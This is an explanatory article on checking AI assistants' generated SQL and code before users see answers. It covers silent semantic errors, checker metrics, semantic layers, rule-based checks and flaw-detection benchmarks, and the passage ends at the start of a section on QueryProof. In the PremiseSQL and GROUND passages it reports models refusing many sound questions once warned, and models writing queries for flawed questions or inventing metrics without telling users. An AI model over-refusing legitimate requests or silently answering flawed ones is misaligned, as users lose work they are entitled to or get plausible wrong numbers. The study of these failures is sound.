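# Checking an AI assistant's generated code and database queries before the user sees the answer

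## How an assistant returns a wrong answer that looks right

Text-to-SQL is the automatic translation of questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Companies use it so that people who cannot write SQL can still query company data. An employee types a request, which can be a question or an instruction, to an AI assistant. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes a query, and the assistant runs it and reports the result in a sentence or two. For some requests the model writes a short program instead, usually in Python. The generator is the model or system that writes the code. A checker is anything that accepts or rejects that code without knowing the right answer; researchers often call it a verifier.

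AI models have become good at writing database queries. Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, trained a model that answers 91% to 94% of questions correctly on two corrected versions of BIRD, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark. Human experts score about 93%. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) reports about 95% accuracy for the assistant that answers its staff's business questions. At that rate, someone who asks twenty questions a week gets about one wrong answer, which usually looks no different from the correct ones.

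### From a request to a number

A database stores its data in tables. Picture a shop with a table called `orders`, where each row is one order:

| order_id | order_date | customer_region | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026-03-05 | Europe | €100 |
| 2 | 2026-03-12 | Europe | €50 |
| 3 | 2026-03-20 | Europe | €30 |
| 4 | 2026-03-23 | North America | €40 |
| 5 | 2026-04-08 | Europe | €70 |

The `order_lines` table has one row for each product in an order. Order 1 contains two products, so it has two rows, and every other order has one. The `refunds` table has a single row, for a €20 refund on order 2.

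A manager asks: "What was our revenue from European customers in March?" The expected answer is €180, the sum of orders 1, 2 and 3. To get there, the assistant collects the schema (the description of the tables, their columns and the links between them) and gives it to the model along with the request. The model writes something like this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(total)
FROM orders
WHERE customer_region = 'Europe'
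  AND order_date >= '2026-03-01'
  AND order_date < '2026-04-01';
```

`FROM orders` names the table. The conditions after `WHERE` keep only the rows for European customers that are dated from 1 March up to, but not including, 1 April. `SUM(total)` adds up the totals in those rows. The database returns 180, and the model writes "Revenue from European customers in March was €180."

Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, built a system for querying a database of 8.6 million Chicago crime records. Their simple version fetches the schema, writes a query, runs it, and summarizes the rows. They score the steps separately because a query can run and return the wrong result, and the summary can misstate a correct result. In one error they describe, the summarizing step miscopied numbers.

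In *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) describe an assistant that has to find the right tables among 70,000 datasets before it writes any SQL. It asks the user when a request is unclear. If the user doesn't reply, it makes an assumption, for example that a question about growth means the last seven or 30 days. That is a sensible default, but it can lead the assistant to answer a different question from the one the user had in mind.

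### €280, €250 and €160

Suppose the model writes this instead. Call it Query A:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.total)
FROM orders
JOIN order_lines
  ON order_lines.order_id = orders.order_id
WHERE orders.customer_region = 'Europe'
  AND orders.order_date >= '2026-03-01'
  AND orders.order_date < '2026-04-01';
```

`JOIN` pairs each order with its lines. Order 1 has two lines, so the join returns it as two rows, each with the full €100. The sum is 100 + 100 + 50 + 30, or €280. People make this mistake too. Google Cloud's *Understanding symmetric aggregates*, a help page for the Looker reporting tool, gives an example with three orders worth $124.84 in total and six order lines. Summing the order totals after the join gives $223.44.

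Query B has a simpler fault. It has no condition on the date:

```sql
SELECT SUM(total)
FROM orders
WHERE customer_region = 'Europe';
```

The April order now counts as well, and the result is €250.

A query could also return €160, which is harder to call wrong. That is the revenue if refunds are subtracted from order totals, as many finance departments would insist. The shop in the example counts revenue before refunds, so the correct answer is €180, but this can't be determined from the request or the schema. Some companies record such decisions in a semantic layer, a maintained list of official metric definitions kept outside individual queries.

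All four figures are positive amounts in euros of about the right size, so a manager who receives €280 has no obvious reason to question it.

### Errors that stop a query and errors that do not

Queries A and B run without errors. If the model had instead asked for `SUM(order_total)`, a column that does not exist, the database would have returned an error message and no number. The assistant could then have passed the message back to the model for another try. This would have taken some time, but the user would not have received a wrong number to base a budget on.

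*TAHOE* (2026), which presents a system for learning from past query errors, calls these two kinds syntax errors and semantic errors. The database engine catches syntax errors by itself, but catching a semantic error requires a known correct answer or a person to check the result. One of the paper's examples is a valid SQL query that returns only the top row when the user wanted ties included.

Once the generator can see the schema, most of the remaining errors are semantic, meaning that the query runs but returns the wrong result. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 500 questions about an Oracle database. Without the schema, 97.6% of its queries failed to run. With the live schema in the prompt and an automatic check of column names, only 13 of the 500 failed to run, but another 174 ran and returned the wrong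 result. A current model would make far fewer errors in total, but wrong results still outnumber failed queries. When the simple assistant that Rao and colleagues built had explicit instructions about the database, 1.5% of its queries failed to run and about 6% ran but returned a wrong result.

Fixing the cause of a crash can leave a query that still fails, but without a visible error. *DRL* (2026) tests a software layer between assistants and company databases. An earlier count of its failures included 93 errors of syntax or data type, mostly because of a fault with ambiguous column names. After that fault was fixed, several queries that used to crash ran to completion but returned the wrong columns. In the final count of 471 failures, 254 were errors of meaning or filtering and 38 were errors of syntax or data type.

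*EntSQL* (2026), a benchmark that requires knowledge from long company documents, sorts 982 failures of a recent model, Qwen 3.6 Max, by type. Wrong filters account for 54.6%, wrong scope (which includes the wrong reporting period) for 14.4%, and wrong aggregation for 10.0%. Query B would fall under filters or scope, and Query A under aggregation. The two toy queries are therefore fairly typical of these failures, although Anthropic traces most of its own assistant's errors to an earlier step, matching a business term with the wrong data.

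Showing the model its error messages does not help much here either. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) tested this with recent models and found that it fixed most crashes other than timeouts, but not the semantic errors. This is expected, because a query that runs produces no error message.

Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, describe wrong answers that look right as "deceptive". When their generator had to answer every request, it got 27% wrong, though errors in the benchmarks' reference answers inflate that figure.

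### Why users seldom notice

People ask for a number because they do not know it, so they have trouble recognizing a wrong one. They can check the code if the assistant shows it and they can read it, but they still miss many errors.

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 people who knew SQL 12 benchmark tasks each. Ten wrote SQL by hand, and the other ten used an assistant based on GPT-4o, which displayed its query in an editable window and ran it only when the user pressed a button. The assistant's users submitted 65 wrong answers out of 120, and 34 of those came from queries that ran without errors and returned a plausible result. Most of the rest were visible failures, such as error messages, empty results and timeouts.

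One task asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people who had the assistant submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and other authors with that surname. The query returned 39, which looks plausible, but the correct answer was 21.

Of the 43 wrong answers from people who wrote their own SQL, 26 were also clean and plausible. This group made fewer errors overall, but with ten people in each group the difference could be chance. Silent errors occur whether a person or an assistant writes the query. Someone who writes a join by hand is better placed to catch them than someone who gets it from an assistant, because they have at least had to think about what the join does.

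In many companies the user never sees the SQL. *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff put questions to an assistant in the company's chat tool. A dashboard shows a figure alongside trend lines and related metrics, so a jump from €180 to €280 would stand out. A chat reply may contain only one or two numbers, and someone who doesn't follow the metric regularly is likely to accept them.

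Distrusting AI in general does not seem to be enough to make people check its answers. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little charting experience made charts with ChatGPT. Several said they distrusted it, and one said it can get "pretty big things wrong", but the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data.

Tests partly solve this problem in ordinary software, where programmers write them once and run them after every change, but a one-off business question has no such test. Anthropic makes this comparison and admits that it has no robust solution for a wrong answer that "looks plausible and is used without objection".

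### Where a check can stand

*Talk Less, Verify More* (Sun, Cai and Kok, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the assistant goes straight from request to code to execution to answer. This leaves the checking to the user. The assistant could do some of it instead, at several points along the way.

- **Before the generator writes anything.** Does the database hold what the request needs, and does "revenue" have one agreed meaning? This is the natural place to catch the gap between €180 and €160.
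- **Between writing the query and running it.** The database can test whether the query is valid without executing it. A model can also attempt reverse translation, which turns the query back into a question in ordinary language for comparison with the request. Query B should come back as something like "What is our total revenue from European customers?", with March missing.
- **On invented data.** A synthetic database is a small made-up database on which the right answer is known or easy to work out. If it includes a March order with two lines, Query A gives itself away.
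- **After the query has run on the real data.** An empty result or a negative revenue figure is grounds for suspicion. €280 is not.
- **Across several attempts.** The assistant can have the generator write the query five times and see whether the results agree.
- **Before the answer goes out.** The sentence should match the result. The assistant must also decide whether to show the answer, withhold it, or send the query back for repair.

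No check at a single point on the path catches all the errors in the example. A and B both pass a validity test, and A also passes a test on an invented database in which every order has one line.

### How to measure a checker

Researchers test generators and checkers on benchmarks that pair each request with a reference query, often called a "gold query", which a person wrote and the benchmark treats as correct. In a hypothetical example with 100 requests, the generator writes 80 correct queries and 20 wrong ones. The checker accepts 72 of the correct queries and 5 of the wrong ones, and the assistant withholds an answer whenever the checker rejects a query.

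| Measure | Definition | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | Share of generated queries that return the same result as the reference query on the benchmark's database | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| False acceptance rate | Share of wrong queries that the checker lets through | 5 of 20, or 25% |
| False rejection rate | Share of correct queries that the checker blocks | 8 of 80, or 10% |
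| Coverage | Share of requests that the assistant answers | 77 of 100, or 77% |
| Selective accuracy | Share of correct answers among those the assistant gives | 72 of 77, or 93.5% |
| AUROC | Probability that a score ranks a random correct query above a random wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect | Correct queries score 0.9 and 0.6, wrong ones 0.7 and 0.2; the correct query wins 3 of 4 pairings, or 0.75 |

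Judging a checker requires both error rates. A checker that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero, but the assistant never answers, while one that accepts everything never blocks a correct query but catches no wrong ones. For checkers that give a score instead of a verdict, AUROC measures how well the scores separate correct queries from wrong ones before anyone has chosen the cut-off for acceptance.

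Coverage and selective accuracy also depend on the generator. Write *a* for the share of generated queries that are correct, *f* for the false acceptance rate and *r* for the false rejection rate. Then:

coverage = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

selective accuracy = *a*(1 − *r*) / coverage

With the checker from the illustration (*f* = 25%, *r* = 10%), selective accuracy is 98.6% if the generator is right 95% of the time and 78% if it is right half the time. High selective accuracy can therefore be due more to a good generator than to a good checker.

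Execution accuracy compares a query's result with the reference query's result on one particular database, so a wrong query can pass by coincidence. If every European order in March had a single line, Query A would return the right total and pass. Zhu and colleagues used this comparison to reward a model during training and measured an average false positive rate of 32.8%.

Most of the evidence on checkers concerns database queries, where a benchmark needs only a database and a reference query for each request, and a computer can compare two results quickly. The evidence for general programs is thinner and mixed. Sun and colleagues tried reverse translation on both kinds of code with older models. It raised accuracy slightly on two SQL benchmarks, but accuracy fell from 29% to 22% on school mathematics problems, which the model solved by writing Python. A translation of the code can match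 the original question even when the code contains a faulty arithmetic step.

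## Deciding whether the request can be answered at all

Before the generator writes anything, the assistant has to decide whether the request has one meaning and whether the database can answer it. If it skips this step, the generator will usually still write a query that runs. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL*, call this "forced answering". One of their examples is a request for "top customers", which could mean the customers who spent the most or ordered most often. A model that picks one meaning without asking may return the wrong customers.

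### Ambiguity, missing data and false premises

A request is ambiguous if several different queries would be fair translations of it. For example, "How did my region do in March?" is ambiguous unless the assistant has information about where the user works.

If the database lacks the data a request needs, no query can answer it correctly. *ABISS* (2026), a benchmark for interactive text-to-SQL systems, gives the example of a request for the administrative staff of a department when no table mentions staff. In the shop from the previous section, "What was our profit in March?" also can't be answered, because no table holds costs. The generator can still produce a number by treating order totals as profit.

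Other requests rest on a false premise. "Which orders were placed in both March and April?" makes sense only if an order can have two dates. A faithful query returns nothing, but a model may change the "and" to an "or" without telling the user and list all five orders. "Why did European revenue rise in April?" is harder to catch because nothing is wrong with the wording. The assistant has to query the data to find out that revenue fell from €180 to €70.

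Researchers draw the line between ambiguous and unanswerable questions in different places. *Query Carefully* (2025), for instance, counts ambiguous questions as unanswerable. The distinction matters because an assistant should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request, but clarification won't help if the request needs a cost column that the database doesn't have.

### Why no later check can choose between €180 and €160

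Suppose the generator subtracts refunds, although the shop does not, and gets €160 instead of €180. Its query uses real columns, selects the right region and month, and joins the refunds correctly. It runs without errors and returns a plausible result.

Translating the query back into English would give something like "What was revenue after refunds from European customers in March?" A model comparing this with the request has no firm basis for objecting, since many companies define revenue that way. A test on a synthetic database needs a known right answer, and someone must decide how to treat refunds before working it out. If the generator writes the query five times and subtracts refunds every time, the agreement shows only that the model tends to subtract them. All these checks compare the query with the request, the data or another query, none of which contains the company's decision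 about refunds, so that decision has to come from a written definition or a person.

### Looking the term up

A semantic layer is the obvious place for that definition. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) gives a typical entry, which defines revenue as the sales amount in the online-sales table, excluding canceled orders. Some semantic layers are software that builds the SQL from such definitions. Others are documents that the assistant adds to the model's prompt, but the model may not apply them. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) adds that a layer can restrict which joins and filters a query may use.

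If the layer has one entry for "revenue", the assistant can use it. If it has two, such as gross and net, the assistant should ask the user which one they mean. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) makes this a fixed rule instead of leaving the choice to the model.

Giving a model definitions makes its answers much more accurate, but too many are still wrong. Rumiantsau and Fokeev gave three models 100 questions about a retail dataset, with and without a four-kilobyte document of definitions and conventions. The document raised accuracy from 46–51% to about 68%, which left nearly a third of the answers wrong. Both work for Cube, which sells semantic layers and so has no reason to understate the gain.

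A lookup also fails when nobody has defined the term. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) tested this with 40 deliberately awkward questions about US vehicle-safety complaints. Sixteen asked for plausible metrics that were missing from the layer, such as a "complaint severity index". Code checked every query for required filters and access rules, and no final query broke them. The model had to judge for itself when to decline an undefined metric, and even the best model responded correctly to these questions only 86% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 invented a growth formula for "year-over-year change" in all three runs. Many human analysts would have done the same, so how serious this is depends on how strict the company wants to be.

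The opposite mistake is to refuse a request that the database can answer. One of the simpler systems in Pillai's comparison gave the model only the tables and columns that a keyword search had found. It rejected several answerable questions because the search had missed the relevant data. An assistant should search the full schema before it tells a user that the data does not exist.

Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, found that a correct semantic layer can lead to a wrong answer. They ran seven models on 1,514 data tasks, with and without a layer written by GPT-5.5, one of the seven. The three strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, normally inspect the data before they answer. With the layer they sometimes skipped this step, and on those runs their accuracy fell from 68% to 31%. In the paper's example, the layer correctly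 describes a price column, and the agent answers from that description without opening the table, so it misses a second column of discounted prices. Averaged over all their runs, the three models lost only 0.4 points, so this is not a reason to do without definitions.

### Asking a model to find the flaw

Where no layer covers the request, the assistant can have a model check the request for flaws. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models do this. The researchers had GPT-5.1 rewrite questions from BIRD and from Spider, an older text-to-SQL benchmark, so that each contained exactly one flaw. The flaws included ambiguous wording, missing conditions, contradictions and requests that SQL cannot express, such as forecasts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and then human reviewers removed the rewrites that did not work, and the reviewers approved 2,248 of 15,192 candidates. For one further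 kind of flaw, the researchers kept the original question and hid part of the schema it needed. The finished benchmark has 1,800 flawed questions, 200 for each of nine kinds of flaw, and pairs each one with its original.

Sixteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese developers answered all 3,600 questions under three different prompts. One simply asked for SQL, one warned that the question might contain errors, and one stated outright that the question was flawed, which was false for half of them. These are the averages over the models:

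| Prompt | Withheld SQL on flawed questions | Noticed the flaw | Named it correctly | Wrote SQL for the originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for SQL | 17.7% | 31.9% | 31.1% | 98.8% |
| Warned of possible errors | 63.5% | 67.2% | 61.9% | 90.3% |
| Stated that there was a flaw | 93.6% | 93.1% | 79.0% | 52.3% |

Models that were simply asked for SQL wrote a misleading query for about 82% of the flawed questions, counting a partial refusal as half a refusal. They noticed the flaw much more often than they withheld the query, so in many cases the model mentioned the problem in its explanation and wrote the query anyway. If the assistant passes on only the resulting number, the user doesn't see the warning.

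Newer models notice more flaws without being asked to look for them. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 noticed 26% of the flaws and GPT-6.1 Sol noticed 42%. Even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, noticed only 49%.

A warning helps, but some models respond by rejecting good questions. DeepSeek V3.2 noticed 90% of the flaws but wrote SQL for fewer than half of the original questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview noticed 71% and wrote SQL for 99.5% of the originals. This difference matters more in a company than in the benchmark, where half the questions are flawed. When warned, the average model called about 70% of flawed questions and 17% of originals invalid. If 50 of 1,000 requests were flawed, it would flag 35 of those and about 165 sound ones, and users would soon learn to ignore its flags. Gemini would catch about as many flaws and flag only about 10 sound requests.

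Models that are told a request has a flaw mostly accept the claim. They then refused nearly half of the original requests, and those were not mainly the ones they would have got wrong. Accuracy on the original requests they did answer rose only from 72% to 76%.

Detection also depends heavily on the kind of flaw. When warned, models noticed 97% of contradictions within a question and 92% of those between a question and the schema, but only 24% of ambiguous questions and 19% of those with unclear intent. The gap between €180 and €160 is an ambiguity, a kind of flaw that models mostly miss. In a sample of 8,000 failures, 73% happened because the model made an unsupported assumption to make the question answerable.

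GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the responses, although both were also among the models tested. To check their scoring, two graduate-level annotators who knew SQL each scored the same 2,160 responses. Agreement between the automatic scorers and the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.96 to 0.97 for withholding SQL, 0.94 to 0.95 for noticing the flaw, and 0.82 to 0.91 for naming it. Excluding each scorer's marks for its own responses changed the averages by less than 0.001. The scoring looks reliable, but I trust the false-rejection results a little less, because BIRD contains faulty questions of its own and the models may have been right to object to some of the originals treated as sound.

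Two other methods do not depend on the wording of a warning. Tian and colleagues trained a model to ask for clarification or decline, using precise questions they had made vague (a date became "recently") and schemas with a column deleted. It averaged 91.5% on their own benchmark, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the benchmark came from the same process as the training data. In *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity*, Liu and Erdelt compare asking the model to flag unclear terms with having it write several queries and checking whether they disagree. Disagreement is a useful sign that the assistant should ask the user a question, but it will not appear if the model resolves the ambiguity the same way every time.

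### Asking the user

Asking the user works best when they know the missing fact. A manager knows which region "my region" means but may not know whether finance subtracts refunds, and a confident guess could make the wrong definition look approved. *ABISS* treats a missing fact about the user as ambiguity, but treats a request that depends on a missing company policy as unanswerable until someone supplies the policy. For the revenue question, the assistant would do better to ask whoever maintains the metric and record the reply.

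Most tests of clarification use a simulated user who already has the right reply. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) also keeps only the questions that the model answers correctly once it has every clarification. This isolates the skill of asking, but Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues at Oracle (2026) point out that users in industry often clarify only part of what is unclear.

Requests can also be unclear in several places at once. *ARCS* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for allowing at most one ambiguity per question, with two or three readings. Even the manager's short question has three ambiguities. "European" could refer to the billing or delivery address, and "March" to the order or payment date. Together with the two definitions of revenue, that makes eight possible queries. Few managers would put up with three questions before getting a number.

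In *Soma-SQL*, Somayajula, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on people for clarification does not scale, and they try to resolve ambiguity automatically, partly by running trial queries. Trial queries can show that a column is empty or that two tables hold the same figures, but they cannot reveal a decision that nobody has written down.

A less disruptive compromise is to answer and state the assumption, such as "Revenue before refunds was €180." A reader who expected refunds to be subtracted can then object. Assistants do not do this reliably, though. When Sourati and colleagues split the work between a planning agent and several specialist agents, the agents stopped stating the assumptions that underspecified questions needed, and accuracy on those questions fell.

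### Why better models still misread requests

Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, studied which failures disappear as models improve. They tested three generations of OpenAI models, o3 (early 2025), GPT-5 (mid-2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026), on two benchmarks. TAG-Bench questions combine exact calculation over databases with judgment and world knowledge, while DAB tasks require multi-step analysis of company data spread across different systems. Each model ran inside Codex, a general coding agent with no components built specifically for data questions.

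On DAB, the agent with GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 35 points higher than the one with o3 and took about a quarter as many turns. Patel and colleagues then sorted the failures on both benchmarks into five clusters:

- a misread task, or reliance on an invalid stand-in for what the user wanted
- the wrong data source, table, field or metric
- mismatched entities, join keys or identifiers
- wrong filtering, aggregation, ranking or output
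- crashes and tool failures

Crashes and tool failures declined with each generation. Over 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining failures were semantic misinterpretation, which covers misread tasks, wrong data and mismatched entities. A query that returned €160 would fall into this category because it used the wrong metric, while Query A's double counting is an aggregation error. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the causes, including those of its own failures, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. The finding is consistent with Anthropic's experience that most of its assistant's errors come from matching a business term with the wrong data.

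The researchers also tested whether background context would help. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the records of 12 sample queries, including which answers were right, and had it write instructions based on them. Adding these instructions to the prompt raised accuracy on 42 other queries by 19 percentage points, or about eight more correct answers. The instructions took under three minutes to write and cost $1.09.

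This experiment is better evidence for teaching the model good working habits than for storing definitions, although Patel and colleagues take it as support for storing knowledge about a company's data. The instructions contained hardly any such knowledge, since the prompt had forbidden dataset names and details from the examples. The model wrote general advice, such as counting each entity once, checking how many rows a join matches, and not substituting a keyword search for a category. With a much longer context that did describe the databases, the agent had to explore less, but accuracy dropped slightly.

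Their broader claim is that newer models can do the work of engineered scaffolding, meaning the planning, debugging and checking steps that developers build around a model to make up for its weaknesses. On TAG-Bench with o3, a purpose-built SQL system beat the general coding agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the general agent was well ahead on both benchmarks, although the TAG-Bench comparison used a partial reconstruction of the purpose-built system, whose full code is not public. Newer agents also got more answers right while using fewer steps for verification and recovery.

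This suggests that checks for ordinary coding slips will become less valuable. It does not show that agents can stop checking, because a count of verification steps does not measure how many of the remaining errors another check would have caught. The advice that raised accuracy by 19 points told the agent to run one quick validation whenever the result might depend on it. Models are also unlikely to absorb a company's definition of revenue, since it is usually private and can change. Patel and colleagues list maintaining such knowledge as an unsolved problem, because changing one definition can make other stored notes wrong without anyone noticing.

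## Running the query and inspecting what comes back

Once the assistant has settled what a request means, the generator writes a query, and ordinary code can check much of it without calling a model. Some of these checks are static, meaning they examine the query without running it, while others need the result. The checks take little compute and give the same outcome every time. But each one catches only the kind of fault someone thought to write a rule for, and Query A, which returned €280 by counting one order twice, passes most of them.

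### From parsing to execution

A careful assistant handles a query in roughly this order:

1. Parse it. A parser turns the text into a tree of clauses, tables and columns, so that later checks can tell a command from the same word inside a quoted value.
2. Match every table and column to the database's catalog, its own list of what exists. The made-up column `order_total` fails here.
3. Reject anything other than a single statement that only reads data.
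4. Compare each join with a list of permitted joins.
5. Run the query on a connection that has no permission to change data, with a time limit and a cap on the number of rows.
6. Inspect the result, and look at the query again to see whether it applied the filters that the request calls for.

*From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) describes a system for querying crash data that follows most of these steps. The system repeats the read-only test immediately before sending the query to the database. If a write command passes both tests, the database will still reject it because the connection is read-only.

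The time limit stops a query that would tie up the database for hours. The row cap protects the assistant from a result with millions of rows, but if the assistant adds up the capped rows in Python, the total will be too low and no error will appear. An assistant that hits the cap should treat the result as incomplete.

Static checks can also cover which rows an employee may see. Pillai's checker confirms that each query contains the filter for the employee's region or dealership. A model that had the metric definitions but not the access rules broke those rules on 35 of 100 questions.

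*DeepEye-SQL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) runs eight checkers in a fixed sequence. It first checks whether the query executes, because examining the sort order of a query that crashes is a waste of effort. It then checks joins, sorting and dates, followed by missing values and empty results. One of its rules replaces "find the rows equal to the maximum" with "sort and take the first row", which is faster but returns only one row when several tie for first place. This can cause the same error as in the *TAHOE* example in the first section, where the user wanted ties included.

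Python programs need more containment than queries, since a program can open files, contact other computers or delete things unrelated to the question. The usual remedy is a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access, only the data the program needs, and limits on time and memory. Static checks are also weaker for Python, because a program can assemble a column name while it runs, and comparing the code with the catalog beforehand won't find that name.

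Queries A and B pass the first five steps. Both only read data and use real columns, and Query A joins orders to their lines correctly.

### What to look for in the result

| Check | Reason for it | Query A (€280) | Query B (€250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty result | A filter may use a value that the database stores differently | Passes | Passes |
| Impossible values | A negative count or a share above 100% points to faulty logic | Passes | Passes |
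| Number of columns | A request for one figure should return one column | Passes | Passes |
| Missing filter or period | The request or the metric definition sets a condition that the query lacks | Passes | Caught |
| Rows repeated by a join | Repeated rows inflate sums and counts | Caught | Passes |

An early version of Pillai's system got an empty result because it filtered for the quarter "Q4 2025" in a column that stored "2025-Q4". Code that only looks for zero rows misses some empty results, because in SQL a sum over no rows returns one row containing NULL, the marker for a missing value, and a count returns one row containing 0. An empty result can also be correct, as it is for orders placed in both March and April, so it is better to take a second look than to reject it automatically.

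Checking the number of columns requires some idea of what the answer should look like. *HarnessSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, compares each result with a blueprint that specifies the expected columns and range of row counts. An assistant answering a live question has to infer its own blueprint from the request.

Researchers also disagree about how much an extra column matters. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) sorts 930 wrong queries by type of error. Of the output format errors, 93% were extra columns, usually only one, and the paper would accept such results because a user can easily find the right column. Lee counts them as wrong because anyone who reads the wrong column gets the wrong number. In a chat assistant, the model picks which figure to report, so an extra column adds some risk, but hardly enough to justify withholding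 the answer.

A period check catches Query B. In its simplest form, it tests whether the query has a date condition when the request mentions a time. Pillai's checker includes this rule but classifies it under cost, because a query without a date filter may read a whole table unnecessarily.

*PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) uses fixed patterns to extract conditions from the wording of the request. If the request mentions 2023, then "2023" must appear in the query, and "top 3" requires sorting and a limit of three rows. For "March", the check must look for a date such as `'2026-03-01'`, because a correct query doesn't contain the name of the month. A crude rule can also accept the wrong period. If the user means March 2026, a query for March 2025 still passes a rule that only requires a date condition for March.

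Tian and Zhang kept their rules narrow because a false alarm sends a correct query for needless repair. On BIRD, 99.4% of the reference queries satisfied every condition the rules extracted. That suggests a false rejection rate of about 0.6%, although correct queries from a model may be written in more varied ways and fail these checks more often.

More surprisingly, using a model as the checker gave worse results than not checking at all. With GPT-4o as the generator, accuracy on BIRD was 65.1% with the rules, 61.8% with no checking and repair step, and 59.1% with a model doing the checking. GPT-4o is an old model and a current one would probably judge better, but the result is a good argument for using a fixed rule wherever one can be written.

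### Catching rows that a join repeats

In Query A, the join turns three orders into four rows. A short extra query reveals this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*), COUNT(DISTINCT orders.order_id)
FROM orders
JOIN order_lines
  ON order_lines.order_id = orders.order_id
WHERE orders.customer_region = 'Europe'
  AND orders.order_date >= '2026-03-01'
  AND orders.order_date < '2026-04-01';
```

The check counts 4 rows but only 3 distinct orders, so at least one order appears more than once. That is correct if the original query is about products sold, since each row stands for one product. But if it sums `orders.total`, which has one value per order, the repeated order's total is added more than once and the result is wrong.

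The row count depends on what is in the tables that day. If every European order in March had a single line, the two numbers would match and Query A would return the correct revenue. The revenue would be wrong as soon as someone bought two products in one order. A static check can find this problem whatever the tables hold, because the schema shows that `order_id` is unique in `orders` but not in `order_lines`, which means the join can repeat an order.

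*Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) gives a rule for how each database operation changes a table's grain, which is what one of its rows stands for, such as an order or an order line. It also gives an algorithm that applies these rules step by step, using only the schema. In the paper's opening example, a report joins revenue by sales channel with units sold by product. The finished report has one row per customer and date, as intended, but both totals are too high. Comparing the shape of the final result with the request would miss this error, so the check has to establish what a row stands for at the point where the query adds up the values.

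*Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) applies the same reasoning to queries written by AI agents and adds the case of a table that keeps every past version of a record. A customer whose details changed during the month appears twice in that table, so joining it to the orders counts the customer's purchases twice.

This method relies on correct declarations of what each row represents and which columns are unique. Many cloud data warehouses do not enforce such declarations, so duplicates can still get in. Whether a join has the opposite fault, dropping orders that have no matching lines, depends on the data. Karayannidis's method can identify the joins where this might happen but cannot determine whether it does.

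Rules in existing text-to-SQL systems are cruder. Li and colleagues' join checker flags unusual conditions, such as two alternatives linked by `OR`, but Query A's join is ordinary. Pillai's grain rule comes closer. When a metric counts orders, the rule rejects queries that count order lines instead of distinct order numbers. But it covers only counts and averages, so Query A, which is a sum, would probably pass.

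In Pillai's tests, a model given only the schema made grain errors on 15 of 100 questions. With the approved definitions in its prompt, it made none, even before any check ran. Writing "revenue is the sum of order totals, one row per order" into a company's semantic layer may do more to prevent an incorrect total like €280 than adding another checker.

A stricter solution is to stop the model from writing joins at all. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a system in which the model interprets the question and chooses from a short list of options, without naming a table or column. A fixed engine then works out the joins, brings the tables to a common grain and builds the SQL. But the assistant can answer only the questions that the engine's description of the data covers.

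### The origin in execution-guided decoding

Running a model's queries to filter them goes back to *Robust Text-to-SQL Generation with Execution-Guided Decoding* (Wang, Tatwawadi and colleagues, 2018). The model keeps several candidates while it writes a query piece by piece. The method runs these unfinished candidates at suitable points and drops any that cause an error or return nothing.

On WikiSQL, a benchmark of simple questions about single Wikipedia tables, this cut the share of queries with execution errors from 10.7% to 0.01% for the best model. Accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 83.8%, because about half of the failing queries became correct and the rest ran but gave wrong answers. By subtraction, wrong answers without a visible fault rose from about 11% to 16% of all questions. A company that fears plausible wrong numbers more than error messages might prefer the original model despite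 its lower accuracy.

The gain was smaller on ATIS, a set of flight questions whose queries use six tables on average. Filtering finished queries reduced execution errors by 4.2 percentage points and raised accuracy by 0.9 points. The next section describes a test in which checking that a query ran and returned rows predicted correctness no better than chance.

### QueryProof

Lee's system, QueryProof, combines most of the checks above, and Lee measured how often they wrongly allow or wrongly block an answer. A small, seven-billion-parameter model writes the SQL and helps interpret terms. Fixed rules, based on the semantic layer and the catalog, determine whether the assistant should answer, ask for clarification, decline or refuse.

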